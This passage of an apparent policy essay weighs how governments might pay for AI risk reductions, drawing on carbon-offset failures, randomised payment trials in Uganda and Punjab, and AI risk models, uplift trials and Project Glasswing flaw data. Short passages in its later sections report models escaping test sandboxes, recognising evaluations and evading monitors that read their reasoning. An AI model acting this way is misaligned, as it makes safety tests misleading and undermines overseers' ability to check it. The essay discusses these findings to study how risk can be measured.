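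Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) reports that critics asked the mechanism's experts to justify the 1% annual reduction and consider a higher one. The standard is still changing, and UNFCCC experts had drafted a second version by mid-2026. Countries can also avoid the standard by trading reductions directly with each other under Article 6.2. Carbon Market Watch (2025), a campaign group, points out that these trades have no binding requirement for a rigorous baseline.

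### The first Paris credits

In February 2026 the Supervisory Body approved the mechanism's first credits, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. To calculate credits for stoves, officials multiply the number of stoves by how much people use them, how much wood each one saves and what share of that wood wouldn't have grown back. Errors multiply too, so if the last three numbers are each 50% too high, the project gets more than three times as many credits as it should.

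UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) states that updated values and more cautious calculations produced about 40% fewer credits than the CDM would have issued. The Supervisory Body's chair, Mkhuthazi Steleki, said that each credit now represents a genuine tonne, but a 40% cut may not be enough to achieve that. If the project were typical of the cookstove projects that Probst and colleagues reviewed, 100 CDM credits would have represented 11 tonnes of real reductions. Cutting the 100 credits to 60 would still leave more than five for each real tonne. The project might be better than average, but the size of the cut alone doesn't show that it is.

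The checks on this project were thin. According to Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026), security risks after the 2021 coup kept the verifiers from visiting Myanmar, so they relied on 22 online interviews to check nearly a million stoves. The letter called for the credits to be suspended and for an independent investigation. Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026) write in *New Rules, Old Questions* that more than 130 groups were still waiting for an answer that October, when the Supervisory Body approved two new methods for cookstoves. They add that households given a new stove may keep using the old one, and that firewood may come from deadwood, crop waste or managed woodlots as well as from natural forests.

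### What defenders of reformed crediting can say

The best reply to this record is that nearly all of it concerns rules that officials have since replaced. Even the Myanmar project began under the CDM, so it doesn't fully test the new baseline standard. Carbon Market Watch, though a sceptic, considers Article 6.4 stronger than the alternative on baselines and additionality.

Private certifiers have also tightened their rules. In February 2025, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality standards for credits that companies buy voluntarily, rejected one cookstove method because it didn't quantify reductions robustly enough (ICVCM 2025). ESG News' *Global Carbon Standards Body ICVCM Approves Three Clean Cookstove Methods* reports that the council later approved three others with stricter rules for measuring fuel use. The certifier behind the rejected method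 is retiring its older rules, and Gold Standard's *Requirements for Baseline Determination in Methodologies* makes updated versions mandatory for credits with a 2026 vintage.

Defenders can also point out that some of the reductions were real, and that cleaner stoves protect people's health whatever they do for the climate. If a government bought the credits without using them as offsets, over-crediting would waste money but add no pollution.

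Romm and colleagues disagree, arguing that Article 6 mostly restates principles that carbon markets had long ignored. Chen and colleagues also think the new systems are similar enough to the CDM to repeat its mistakes. The defenders are right that old studies can't settle how new rules will perform, and by July 2026 the mechanism had completed only one issuance, far too few to judge it by. The reforms look most promising where the old error was a bad number, such as the share of firewood that grows back, and weaker where the developer knows its own plans and officials don't. An AI subsidy would depend heavily on that kind of knowledge.

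### Crediting tonnes and crediting AI risk

Carbon offset schemes went wrong under fairly favorable conditions. At the refrigerant factories, meters could measure how much gas was incinerated, and only the baseline was in doubt. For catastrophic AI risk, both the baseline and the actual level are estimates. If a developer lowers the yearly risk from 8 basis points to 5, there will almost certainly be no catastrophe at either level, so experience won't show whether the risk really fell. Scientists detected the rise in HFC-23 by sampling the air, but there is no equivalent way to measure the world's total AI risk.

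Tonnes are also interchangeable. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Myanmar warms the planet as much as one from Korea, so a trade between them can make sense if the credit represents a real reduction. Suppose an AI company builds a security tool that reduces the risk of a catastrophe caused by hackers by an estimated basis point, and in return gets permission to train a system that adds an estimated basis point of risk from loss of control. The total risk to the public stays the same only if both estimates are right. If they're wrong and a catastrophe follows, nobody can undo it, whereas it is at least possible to remove excess carbon dioxide from the air.

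Calel and colleagues could match Jangi with Surajbari because they had 1,350 wind farms to search. There are only a few leading AI developers, they differ in many ways at once, and their safety methods spread from one to another, so a comparable unsubsidized developer would be hard to find. On the other hand, a regulator overseeing five companies can station inspectors in each of them, which nobody could do for a million stoves, though the inspectors would learn more about a developer's current work than about its baseline.

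## Randomised trials of paying people to avoid harm

The economists who checked India's wind farms had to search for unsubsidised farms that resembled the subsidised ones. A randomised controlled trial creates a comparison group in advance. Researchers decide by lottery who is offered payment, and the people who miss out form the control group. Since only chance separates the groups, the harm in the control group is a good estimate of the harm the others would have caused without the offer, so nobody has to forecast a baseline.

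### Paying Ugandan landowners to keep their trees

*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,099 forest owners in 121 villages in western Uganda. Public lotteries put 60 of the villages in the payment group, where a local conservation charity offered owners 70,000 shillings ($28) a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. The scheme ran for two years from 2011, and the charity made spot checks and paid in cash at the end of each year. The average owner had two hectares and could earn $56 a year, about 5% of average household income.

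Satellite images taken about a year and a half into the scheme showed that the payment villages had lost 4.2% of their tree cover and the control villages 9.1%. The payments therefore prevented about half the loss, even though only 32% of owners had enrolled. Most of the others hadn't heard of the scheme, didn't understand it or had missed the sign-up. Some feared it was a ploy to take their land.

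Poor publicity may have helped the scheme save trees. Jayachandran and colleagues used the control villages to predict how much each owner in the payment villages would have felled without the scheme, and found that owners likely to fell trees were no less willing to enrol than the others. They calculate that if the 32% who enrolled had been the owners who would have felled least, the scheme would have saved no trees, even though every participant would have kept the contract and been paid. AI companies would all hear about a subsidy worth billions of dollars and would have staff to work out whether joining was profitable, so a government couldn't assume that the companies likely to create the most risk would be as willing to enrol as the rest.

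An owner might also have protected the enrolled forest and felled trees somewhere else, so Jayachandran and colleagues measured tree cover across whole villages, including land outside the contracts and land belonging to people who hadn't enrolled. They checked whether control villages close to payment villages lost more trees, whether timber dealers visited control villages more often, and whether the scheme looked more effective near government reserves where owners could have felled illegally. They found no displaced felling in any of these tests. But timber and charcoal from the region are sold in a national market, and they couldn't have detected a small increase in felling spread across the rest of Uganda.

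The scheme cost $0.46 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it delayed, of which $0.20 went to owners and $0.26 to monitoring and other running costs. A delayed tonne is worth much less than one avoided forever, which American officials then valued at $39. Jayachandran and colleagues assumed that owners would catch up on their felling within four years of the last payment, which made the delay worth $1.11 a tonne, or 2.4 times the cost. If the owners caught up immediately, the benefit would be 0.8 times the cost.

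These sums leave out a loss to the owners' neighbours. Owners in the payment villages were 17 percentage points less likely to let others gather firewood in their forests. J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*, a summary by a research network that specialises in such trials, notes that people without land are generally poorer than landowners.

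### After the payments stopped

By December 2016, three years after the payments ended, felling had resumed. The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) estimates that the former payment villages had been losing 7.4% of their tree cover a year, compared with 8.3% in the control villages. Their total loss since 2011 was still smaller, at 37.4% compared with 46.6%, and the gap had grown from 4.9 to 9.2 percentage points. That growth could be due to chance, but even a constant gap means a lasting delay in felling, which raises the estimated benefit to about 15 times the cost.

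*Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, a separate, non-randomised study of 268 people that compared recipients with non-recipients, reached a similar conclusion. Four years after the scheme ended, former recipients no longer felled fewer trees than non-recipients, but they still had the trees they had saved earlier.

Permanence and additionality can conflict. The World Bank points out that owners who keep protecting a forest after payments end may never have intended to clear it. A government that rewarded only reductions that outlast the payments could therefore favour those that needed no payment. AI safeguards vary in how long they last without a subsidy. A company can stop monitoring its systems the day the subsidy ends, but a repaired security flaw usually stays repaired.

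Payments might also weaken people's willingness to do good for free. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 753 of the Ugandan owners six years after the payments ended. The owners could choose between native tree seedlings and eucalyptus, which earns money faster but harms soil and groundwater. Owners in the former payment villages chose native trees 61% of the time and those in the control villages 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. This is reassuring about small payments to landowners, but it is weak evidence about safety researchers whose employer starts earning billions from their work.

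### Paying Punjabi farmers not to burn

In the Indian state of Punjab, farmers burn the stalks left from the rice harvest so they can sow wheat quickly. The smoke spreads to Delhi and shortens many lives. *Money (Not) to Burn* (Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether paying farmers would stop the burning, in a trial of 1,668 farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 harvest.

In the trial described in J-PAL's *The impact of payments for ecosystem services on crop burning in India*, farmers in 58 villages could earn money only after an inspector confirmed that none of their fields had burned. The rate was 800 rupees an acre (about $10) in 30 of these villages and 1,600 rupees in the other 28. In another 62 villages, the total was also 800 rupees an acre, but farmers received a quarter or half of it within days of signing and could keep that part even if they burned their fields.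 The remaining 51 villages received no offer.

About 72% of farmers signed up under either kind of contract. Of those offered payment on proof, 8.5% later showed that they hadn't burned, compared with about 18% of those offered part payment in advance. Satellite images showed that 90.1% of farmers burned in villages that received no offer. Payment on proof made no detectable difference to that rate, so the money seems to have gone to farmers who wouldn't have burned anyway. Part payment in advance reduced burning by 7.7 percentage points.

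Under payment on proof, farmers had to spend money first and trust a stranger to repay them. Renting a baler, a machine that bundles the stalks for removal, cost around 1,000 rupees an acre, or 5,000 rupees for a typical farm. Fewer than half of the farmers had that much in savings, and only 7% completely trusted non-governmental organisations. In an earlier version of the paper, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2023) report that doubling the rate to 1,600 rupees did not significantly increase compliance, which suggests that the size of the payment wasn't the only obstacle.

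Distrust may have been a larger problem than a shortage of cash. In a later survey, 92.2% of the farmers offered an advance said they had expected to receive the rest of the money, compared with 85.4% of those offered payment on proof. The groups gave similar answers about whether a shortage of cash had limited their choices. But farmers who were distrustful at the outset didn't respond especially well to the advance, so this explanation is tentative.

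The Ugandan charity also paid only afterwards, and its scheme worked. One likely reason is that leaving a tree standing requires no cash, while clearing a field without fire does. A large AI developer can easily finance a safety project for a year while it waits for a subsidy, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software might need some of the money before they start.

*Extinguishing the Blaze* (Gandhi, 2025) reports another Punjabi trial, which subsidised rice seed that matures early and so leaves farmers more time to clear their fields. The subsidy increased the area that farmers harvested sustainably by 123% compared with the control group, and by 158% when combined with training. Paying for the means of avoiding harm can evidently work when it removes the real obstacle. France's subsidies for clean-up equipment tended to raise pollution, which shows why it helps to check the result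 against a control group.

### What a control group does and doesn't settle

A control group corrects for trends unrelated to the payment. ThePrint's *Punjab didn't end stubble burning with bans. Gurudwaras played a role too* (2026) cites government figures showing that stubble fires in Punjab fell from nearly 80,000 in 2020 to 5,114 in 2025. The operators of a payment scheme with a 2020 baseline could have claimed credit for the whole decline. If a lottery had decided which farmers were offered payment, the same trend would have appeared in both groups and cancelled out. CEEW's *Punjab Farmers Need Timely Nudges, Not Just Awareness, to Stop Stubble Burning* (2026) adds that fire counts are hard to interpret because burning patterns have changed and satellites miss some fires.

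Measurement errors can also cancel out in a comparison between two groups, if they affect both alike. In the 2023 version of the Punjab paper, the computer model that classified fields from satellite images was right only about 80% of the time. Depending on where the researchers set its threshold, it classified either 9% or 20% of the farmers in the control group as not having burned. The estimated effect of an advance changed much less, from 8 to 11.5 percentage points. This matters for AI, where the absolute level of risk is so hard to measure, because a flawed measure can still reveal a difference between groups.

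The lottery also deals with adverse selection when researchers compare everyone who received an offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't. If the only people who enrol are those who would have caused no harm anyway, the two groups do equally well and the measured effect is zero. The comparison therefore gives the offer's average additionality, which is the harm it prevents per person who receives it.

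A randomised trial can't identify which participants changed their behaviour. Of every 100 Punjabi farmers offered an advance, about 18 proved they hadn't burned their crop residue. The control villages suggest that about 10 of these would have avoided burning anyway, so only about 8 changed what they did. Another 54 signed, kept the advance and never earned the rest. Even with the money paid to farmers who didn't change their behaviour, Jack and colleagues put the cost at $3,600 to $5,400 per life saved. The cost was this low because the scheme offered about $10 an acre to prevent burning that did roughly $8,000 of harm per acre. An AI subsidy priced at $340 billion per basis point would have no such margin between the payment and the harm prevented.

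Better contracts can reduce payments for harm that people would have avoided anyway. Payment schemes often let landowners choose which part of their forest to enrol, so they can pick the part they never planned to clear. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) reports a trial in Mexico of a contract that required owners to enrol all their forest. Fewer owners complied, but deforestation was 41% lower than under the usual contract. The scheme became 4.6 times as cost-effective, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Redesigning Payments for Ecosystem Services in Mexico to Increase Cost-Effectiveness*. The trial had only 63 farmers, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the principle would apply to an AI developer that wanted payment for its safest project while leaving a riskier one outside the scheme.

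A trial doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere. Payment on proof succeeded with Ugandan forest owners and failed with Punjabi farmers, and neither result is much evidence about how software companies would respond. A national scheme would also affect prices and attract newcomers, which a trial in a few villages is too small to do.

### What could be randomised for AI

A government couldn't learn much by subsidising some frontier developers and not others. Suppose six took part and a lottery chose three to subsidise. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the subsidised companies would turn out to be the three safest one time in 20 even if the subsidy had no effect. The companies also react to one another, as the race models assume. Subsidising three would change what the other three did, so their behaviour would no longer show what happens without a subsidy.

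A defensive tool has far more users. Suppose a company builds an AI tool that finds and repairs security flaws, and a government lists 200 hospitals that could use it. A lottery gives the tool to 100 of them immediately and to the rest a year later. Hospitals that share computer systems enter the lottery as one unit, like the owners in one Ugandan village. The government then compares the two groups, including any hospital that received the tool but never switched it on.

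The number of flaws reported would be a poor outcome measure, because a flaw-finding tool produces more reports even if no one becomes safer. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that maintainers follow up less on flaws that AI discovered. It also notes that Google paused part of its reward programme for such reports in October 2026 amid a surge of AI spam.

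It would be better to hire independent testers who try to break into every hospital within the same time limit, without knowing which ones have the tool. The government could also count real attacks that interrupt patient care. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a comparable trial at a large American healthcare organisation, sending ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They concluded that common forms of security training offer limited value. HR Dive reports that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training material.

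Suppose the testers break into 40 of the 100 hospitals without the tool and 25 of the 100 with it. In the subsidy formula, *B* is now 40 and *E* is 25. At $1 million per break-in prevented, the tool's maker earns $15 million and can't increase this by exaggerating anybody's plans. But with so few hospitals, the 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably consistent with the result, is wide, from about 2 to 28 break-ins prevented. With 1,000 hospitals in each group and the same rates, it would be about 11 to 19 per 100 hospitals.

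Chance also makes it profitable to enter useless tools. Hospitals with a tool that does nothing will still do better than those without it in about half of trials. If the maker is paid in those trials and owes nothing in the rest, a useless tool earns about $2.8 million on average in a trial of 200 hospitals. Paying only for the low end of the confidence interval would nearly eliminate that reward, but it would also cut the payment for the useful tool from $15 million to about $2 million.

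Real attacks create a further problem, because criminals who fail at one hospital may try another. Suppose each group would suffer 40 attacks without the tool. The tool prevents 15 in its own group, but 5 of those move to the control group. The government then sees 25 attacks against 45 and pays for 20, although the total fell by only 10. To detect this, it could protect a larger share of hospitals in some regions than in others and check whether unprotected hospitals suffered more attacks in the regions with more protection. A trial with software projects could have the opposite bias. Many projects share code, so a repair in one may also protect projects in the control group, and the trial would then underestimate the benefit.

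Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure the effect of the tool, which may differ from the effect of the subsidy. The maker might have built and sold the tool without public money, as Anthropic ran Project Glasswing without a subsidy. To test the subsidy, the government would have to randomise the payment itself, as researchers did in Uganda and Punjab. For instance, it could take a large group of open-source projects, offer half of them a reward for passing an independent security test, and give the other half the same test without a reward.

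Trials also become impractical as the harm becomes rarer. If 2% of hospitals suffer a severe attack each year and the tool halves that rate, a one-year trial needs about 2,300 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate is one in 10,000, the trial needs about 470,000 in each group. So a trial would have to measure common, smaller harms, and the government would need a separate argument for how preventing them affects the chance of a catastrophe. No trial of any size could measure the tool's effect on a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, because the catastrophe would strike the protected and unprotected groups together.

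## What can be measured about AI risk and defensive tools

To convert the break-ins prevented in a hospital trial into basis points, a government would need to estimate how much such break-ins add to the chance of a catastrophe. Analysts usually do this with a risk model, in which they divide a possible disaster into steps, assign each step a number and multiply the numbers.

### A risk model with three numbers

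In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that each success does. For catastrophic risk, the last number can be the chance that a successful attack grows into a catastrophe. If *N* is the number of serious attempts a year, *P* the chance of success and *C* the chance of catastrophic scale, the yearly risk is roughly

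*N* × *P* × *C*

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and 0.5% of successes become catastrophes. The risk is 0.1% a year, or 10 basis points. A safeguard that halves the chance of success removes 5 basis points. With a subsidy of $340 billion per basis point, its developer earns $1.7 trillion.

Nobody knows any of the three numbers precisely. Suppose each has a 90% chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate, and the errors are independent. The errors partly cancel, so the 90% range for the product extends by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction. The right payment could then be from about $250 billion to $11 trillion, even if everyone agrees that the safeguard halves the chance of success. It also matters whether the payment is based on the median or the mean. The mean is $3.3 trillion, nearly twice the median, because the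 possible payments extend much further above the median than below it.

Proportional reductions in risk are easier to establish than absolute reductions in basis points. A trial might show convincingly that a safeguard halves successful attacks, but the safeguard is worth a tenth as much if the underlying risk is 1 basis point instead of 10.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covering crimes from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. For one model, nine security experts estimated how the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks (problems from a standard test set). A language model simulating five experts made these estimates for all nine models.

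Where both groups made estimates, the language model's probabilities stayed within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, so if one group's figures are 70% lower for two factors, its total is 91% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts locate their disagreements. That is a sensible use for a risk model, but the estimates are far from reliable enough to calculate payments.

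Their models also depend on benchmarks that can become too easy for AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used. Once every new system scores near the maximum, researchers can't use the benchmark to tell whether a new system is more dangerous than the one before it.

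The data are best for total harm. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented 1% of this harm would be worth between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, 1% of which is $166 million. The evidence is weakest on how much a developer reduces harm by restricting who can use a model, which is one of the things a subsidy might pay for. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too weak to support a numerical estimate.

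Loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond effective human control, is even harder to measure. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that existing tests mostly measure isolated failures, and that there is no agreed way to combine their results into an estimate of overall risk. It proposes measuring 13 aspects of a system's motives, its ability to do harm and its skill at evading monitoring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the factors that could lead to extinction, including weak safeguards, but deliberately gives them no weights and does not estimate the probability of extinction.

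### Trials of how much AI helps

Researchers can directly measure one part of a risk model, how much AI helps novices, by giving AI to some novices and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks resembling the steps in making a virus. Over eight weeks, half could use leading AI models, while the other half could use the internet but not AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

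Suppose novices would pose 1 basis point of risk without AI, the risk rises in proportion to their success, and a safeguard eliminates AI's effect on that success. Under the central estimate of this effect, the safeguard removes about 0.4 basis points of risk and is worth $143 billion. Its value rises to $551 billion at the top of the range. At the bottom, AI lowers novices' success, so the safeguard increases risk and its developer owes $88 billion.

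Tests done on a computer give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Under the same assumptions, the safeguard would be worth $816 billion. The laboratory trial is closer to what a real attacker would have to do, because participants had to handle cells and equipment as well as answer questions. But it tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. Today's models may help considerably more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still hard to judge how much material barriers hinder people who want such weapons.

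### Benchmarks that improve when the risk doesn't

Benchmarks are faster than trials, and developers can run them on every new model. However, Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A subsidy based on those scores would have paid developers for making their models more capable. They were already doing that without a subsidy, and it may have increased the risk.

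Newer tests can measure safety separately from capability, but a government would still have to weigh one against the other. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's latest model was less likely to break out of isolated environments in controlled tests, and that it was also better at finding security flaws. A payment based only on the drop in escapes would not account for the improvement in hacking ability, which could help defenders or attackers.

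Models also increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tests. Its successor recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. The measured rate falls from 10% to 2%, although behaviour in ordinary use has not improved. The developer may not have intended this or even be aware of it. More realistic tests would help, but a large subsidy would give developers a reason to train models on situations resembling the tests.

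### Forecasts that time can't settle

Forecasters can estimate the chance of catastrophe without modeling each step that leads to it, but their estimates differ too much to be used to set a payment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would earn about $10 trillion under the experts' estimate and $1.3 trillion under the superforecasters'.

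The sums are even larger in scenarios with a faster race. Gan considers a rule under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In one illustration, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and in another from 25% to 10%. At the price derived from Jones, those reductions would cost $1,190 trillion and $510 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. The percentages are only assumptions, but a government that believed either reduction was real would have to pay less than the full price.

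Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't help much in choosing between risk estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10 basis points a year and another at 5, and an official initially finds them equally believable. The official would need about 6,000 years without a catastrophe to conclude that the lower figure is 20 times as likely as the higher one. Even a catastrophe in the first year would only make the higher figure twice as likely as the lower.

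### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Defensive tools look more measurable, because an inspector can check whether a security flaw has been repaired. Project Glasswing is the best test case so far. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high-severity or critical. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

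Anthropic (2026) also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and keeps a public dashboard of the results. By 2 November, the dashboard showed:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
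| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

More than half of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. A subsidy for each candidate flaw would pay for 60 times as many flaws as a subsidy for each fix. It would also encourage people to find more candidates, which are already plentiful. Most of these maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

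Even the number of fixes is in dispute. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, could count only 217. Some of the difference may be fixes that Anthropic hasn't yet described publicly, since it withholds details until users have had time to update. But in September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's lists didn't match one another. The security expert Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic releases too little detail for outsiders to check its data.

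Severity ratings are also unsettled. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that severe. A subsidy for serious flaws would therefore pay for almost twice as many if it relied on the developer's own model instead of the maintainers' ratings.

However, the dashboard leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, which may be the larger benefit. Companies that repair their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

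Most flaws never lead to an attack, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of the harm avoided. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%. At that rate, about 8 of the 629 repaired flaws would have led to attacks. The rate could rise as AI makes attacks cheaper, though exploiting a flaw is still far from causing a catastrophe.

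The benefit of a repair also depends on how many other flaws remain. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* compares a program with 6 flaws to one with 6,000. Fixing one flaw removes a sixth of the ways into the first program but makes almost no difference to the second, because an attacker can use one of the others. A government that paid the same for every fix would therefore overpay most for the software with the most flaws, at least until developers had fixed nearly all of them.

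### Whether others would have found the flaws

A repair is additional only if nobody else would have made it in time. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Anthropic would get credit for the whole increase if the baseline were set from past years. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

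Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a software flaw and working out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range from 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is less clear. It found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that developers had already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model may help mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter, which would save maintainers time.

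Companies that sell competing tools have run their own tests. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested, some of them small and cheap, detected one of the best-known flaws that Mythos discovered when they were given the relevant piece of code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports that none of several models found the flaw when given the whole file, and none reliably identified it even when shown the right function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* concludes that AISLE's result is weak evidence of whether the other models could have made the discovery. That seems right, since recognising a flaw is much easier once somebody has pointed to it.

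Duplicate reports are better evidence because they come from people searching independently. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimates in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. Other messages in the *oss-sec mailing list archives* (2026) describe the same pattern in the Linux kernel. These duplicates are reported while the flaws are still secret, so the share of flaws that somebody else would eventually have found is probably higher.

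Some of Anthropic's reports came too late to cause a repair. Garrity found that maintainers had repaired 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes a case in which AISLE had already found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that secures much of the internet's traffic. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as fixed if the repair appeared after the report. This definition excludes the 18 flaws, but it would include a flaw whose maintainer was about to release a repair anyway.

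The subsidy for a repair should depend on whether attackers would have used the flaw before other defenders fixed it. Suppose a tool leads to 100 repairs. Other defenders would have fixed 70 of the flaws before any attack, nobody would ever have found another 20, and attackers would have used the remaining 10. Only those 10 repairs prevented harm. To estimate how many flaws other defenders would have fixed, the government could hire a second team to search the same code with the best other tools before seeing the first team's results. Anthropic already publishes a dated digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that the company hasn't changed the details. If it published the fingerprints promptly, an auditor could also see who found each flaw first.

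### How long a repair helps

The repair may last for years even though its additional benefit soon runs out. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If one of those models would have led to the same repair in December, a repair in June provides six months of extra safety. Those months could be valuable because attackers might get similar models at the same time. But a payment for permanent protection would be far too high, as it would be for the Ugandan trees that their owners later felled.

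Better models also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so software that was safe from attackers last year may not be safe this year. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge of critical flaws in October 2026 and expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time. Publishing a fix can create a temporary danger. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that a freely available model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

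Suppose a tool removes 3 basis points of risk in its first year. If its effect then shrinks by half every year, it removes 6 basis points in total and is worth about $2 trillion. If the effect shrinks by only a tenth each year, the total is 30 basis points, worth $10.2 trillion. Nobody could tell which rate was right when the tool came out. Paying for each year separately would avoid guessing, though officials would need a new baseline every year that included the tools others had built by then.

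Some defences should last longer than individual repairs. Anthropic suggests using its models to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, which would eliminate a whole type of flaw. The company hopes Glasswing will help give defenders a permanent advantage. This is possible because defenders can search their own code before releasing it, but the first few months can't show whether it will happen.

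### Two safeguards and one reduction

Several companies may contribute to the same reduction in risk. Suppose the risk is 1%, and two developers each introduce a safeguard that halves it. One safeguard alone brings the risk down to 0.5%, and both together bring it down to 0.25%. They remove 0.75 percentage points between them, but the government could divide the credit in several ways:

| Method | Credit for each developer | Total |
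|---|---|---|
| As if each safeguard came first | 0.5 points | 1.0 |
| As if each came last | 0.25 points | 0.5 |
| Shapley shares | 0.375 points | 0.75 |

A safeguard's Shapley share is the average reduction in risk it adds across every possible order of adding the safeguards. Here each one adds 0.5 percentage points if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, which averages to 0.375. The shares always sum to the actual total reduction, so the government pays $25.5 trillion for 75 basis points. It would pay $34 trillion if it treated both safeguards as first and $17 trillion if it treated both as last.

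Shapley shares prevent over-crediting, but they can still reward the wrong decision. Suppose each safeguard costs the equivalent of 0.3 points of risk reduction. With one already in place, the other adds only 0.25 points, so it isn't worth buying. Yet its developer would be paid for 0.375 points and would build it anyway. Paying each developer as if its safeguard came last avoids this, because the payment then equals what the public would lose without that safeguard.

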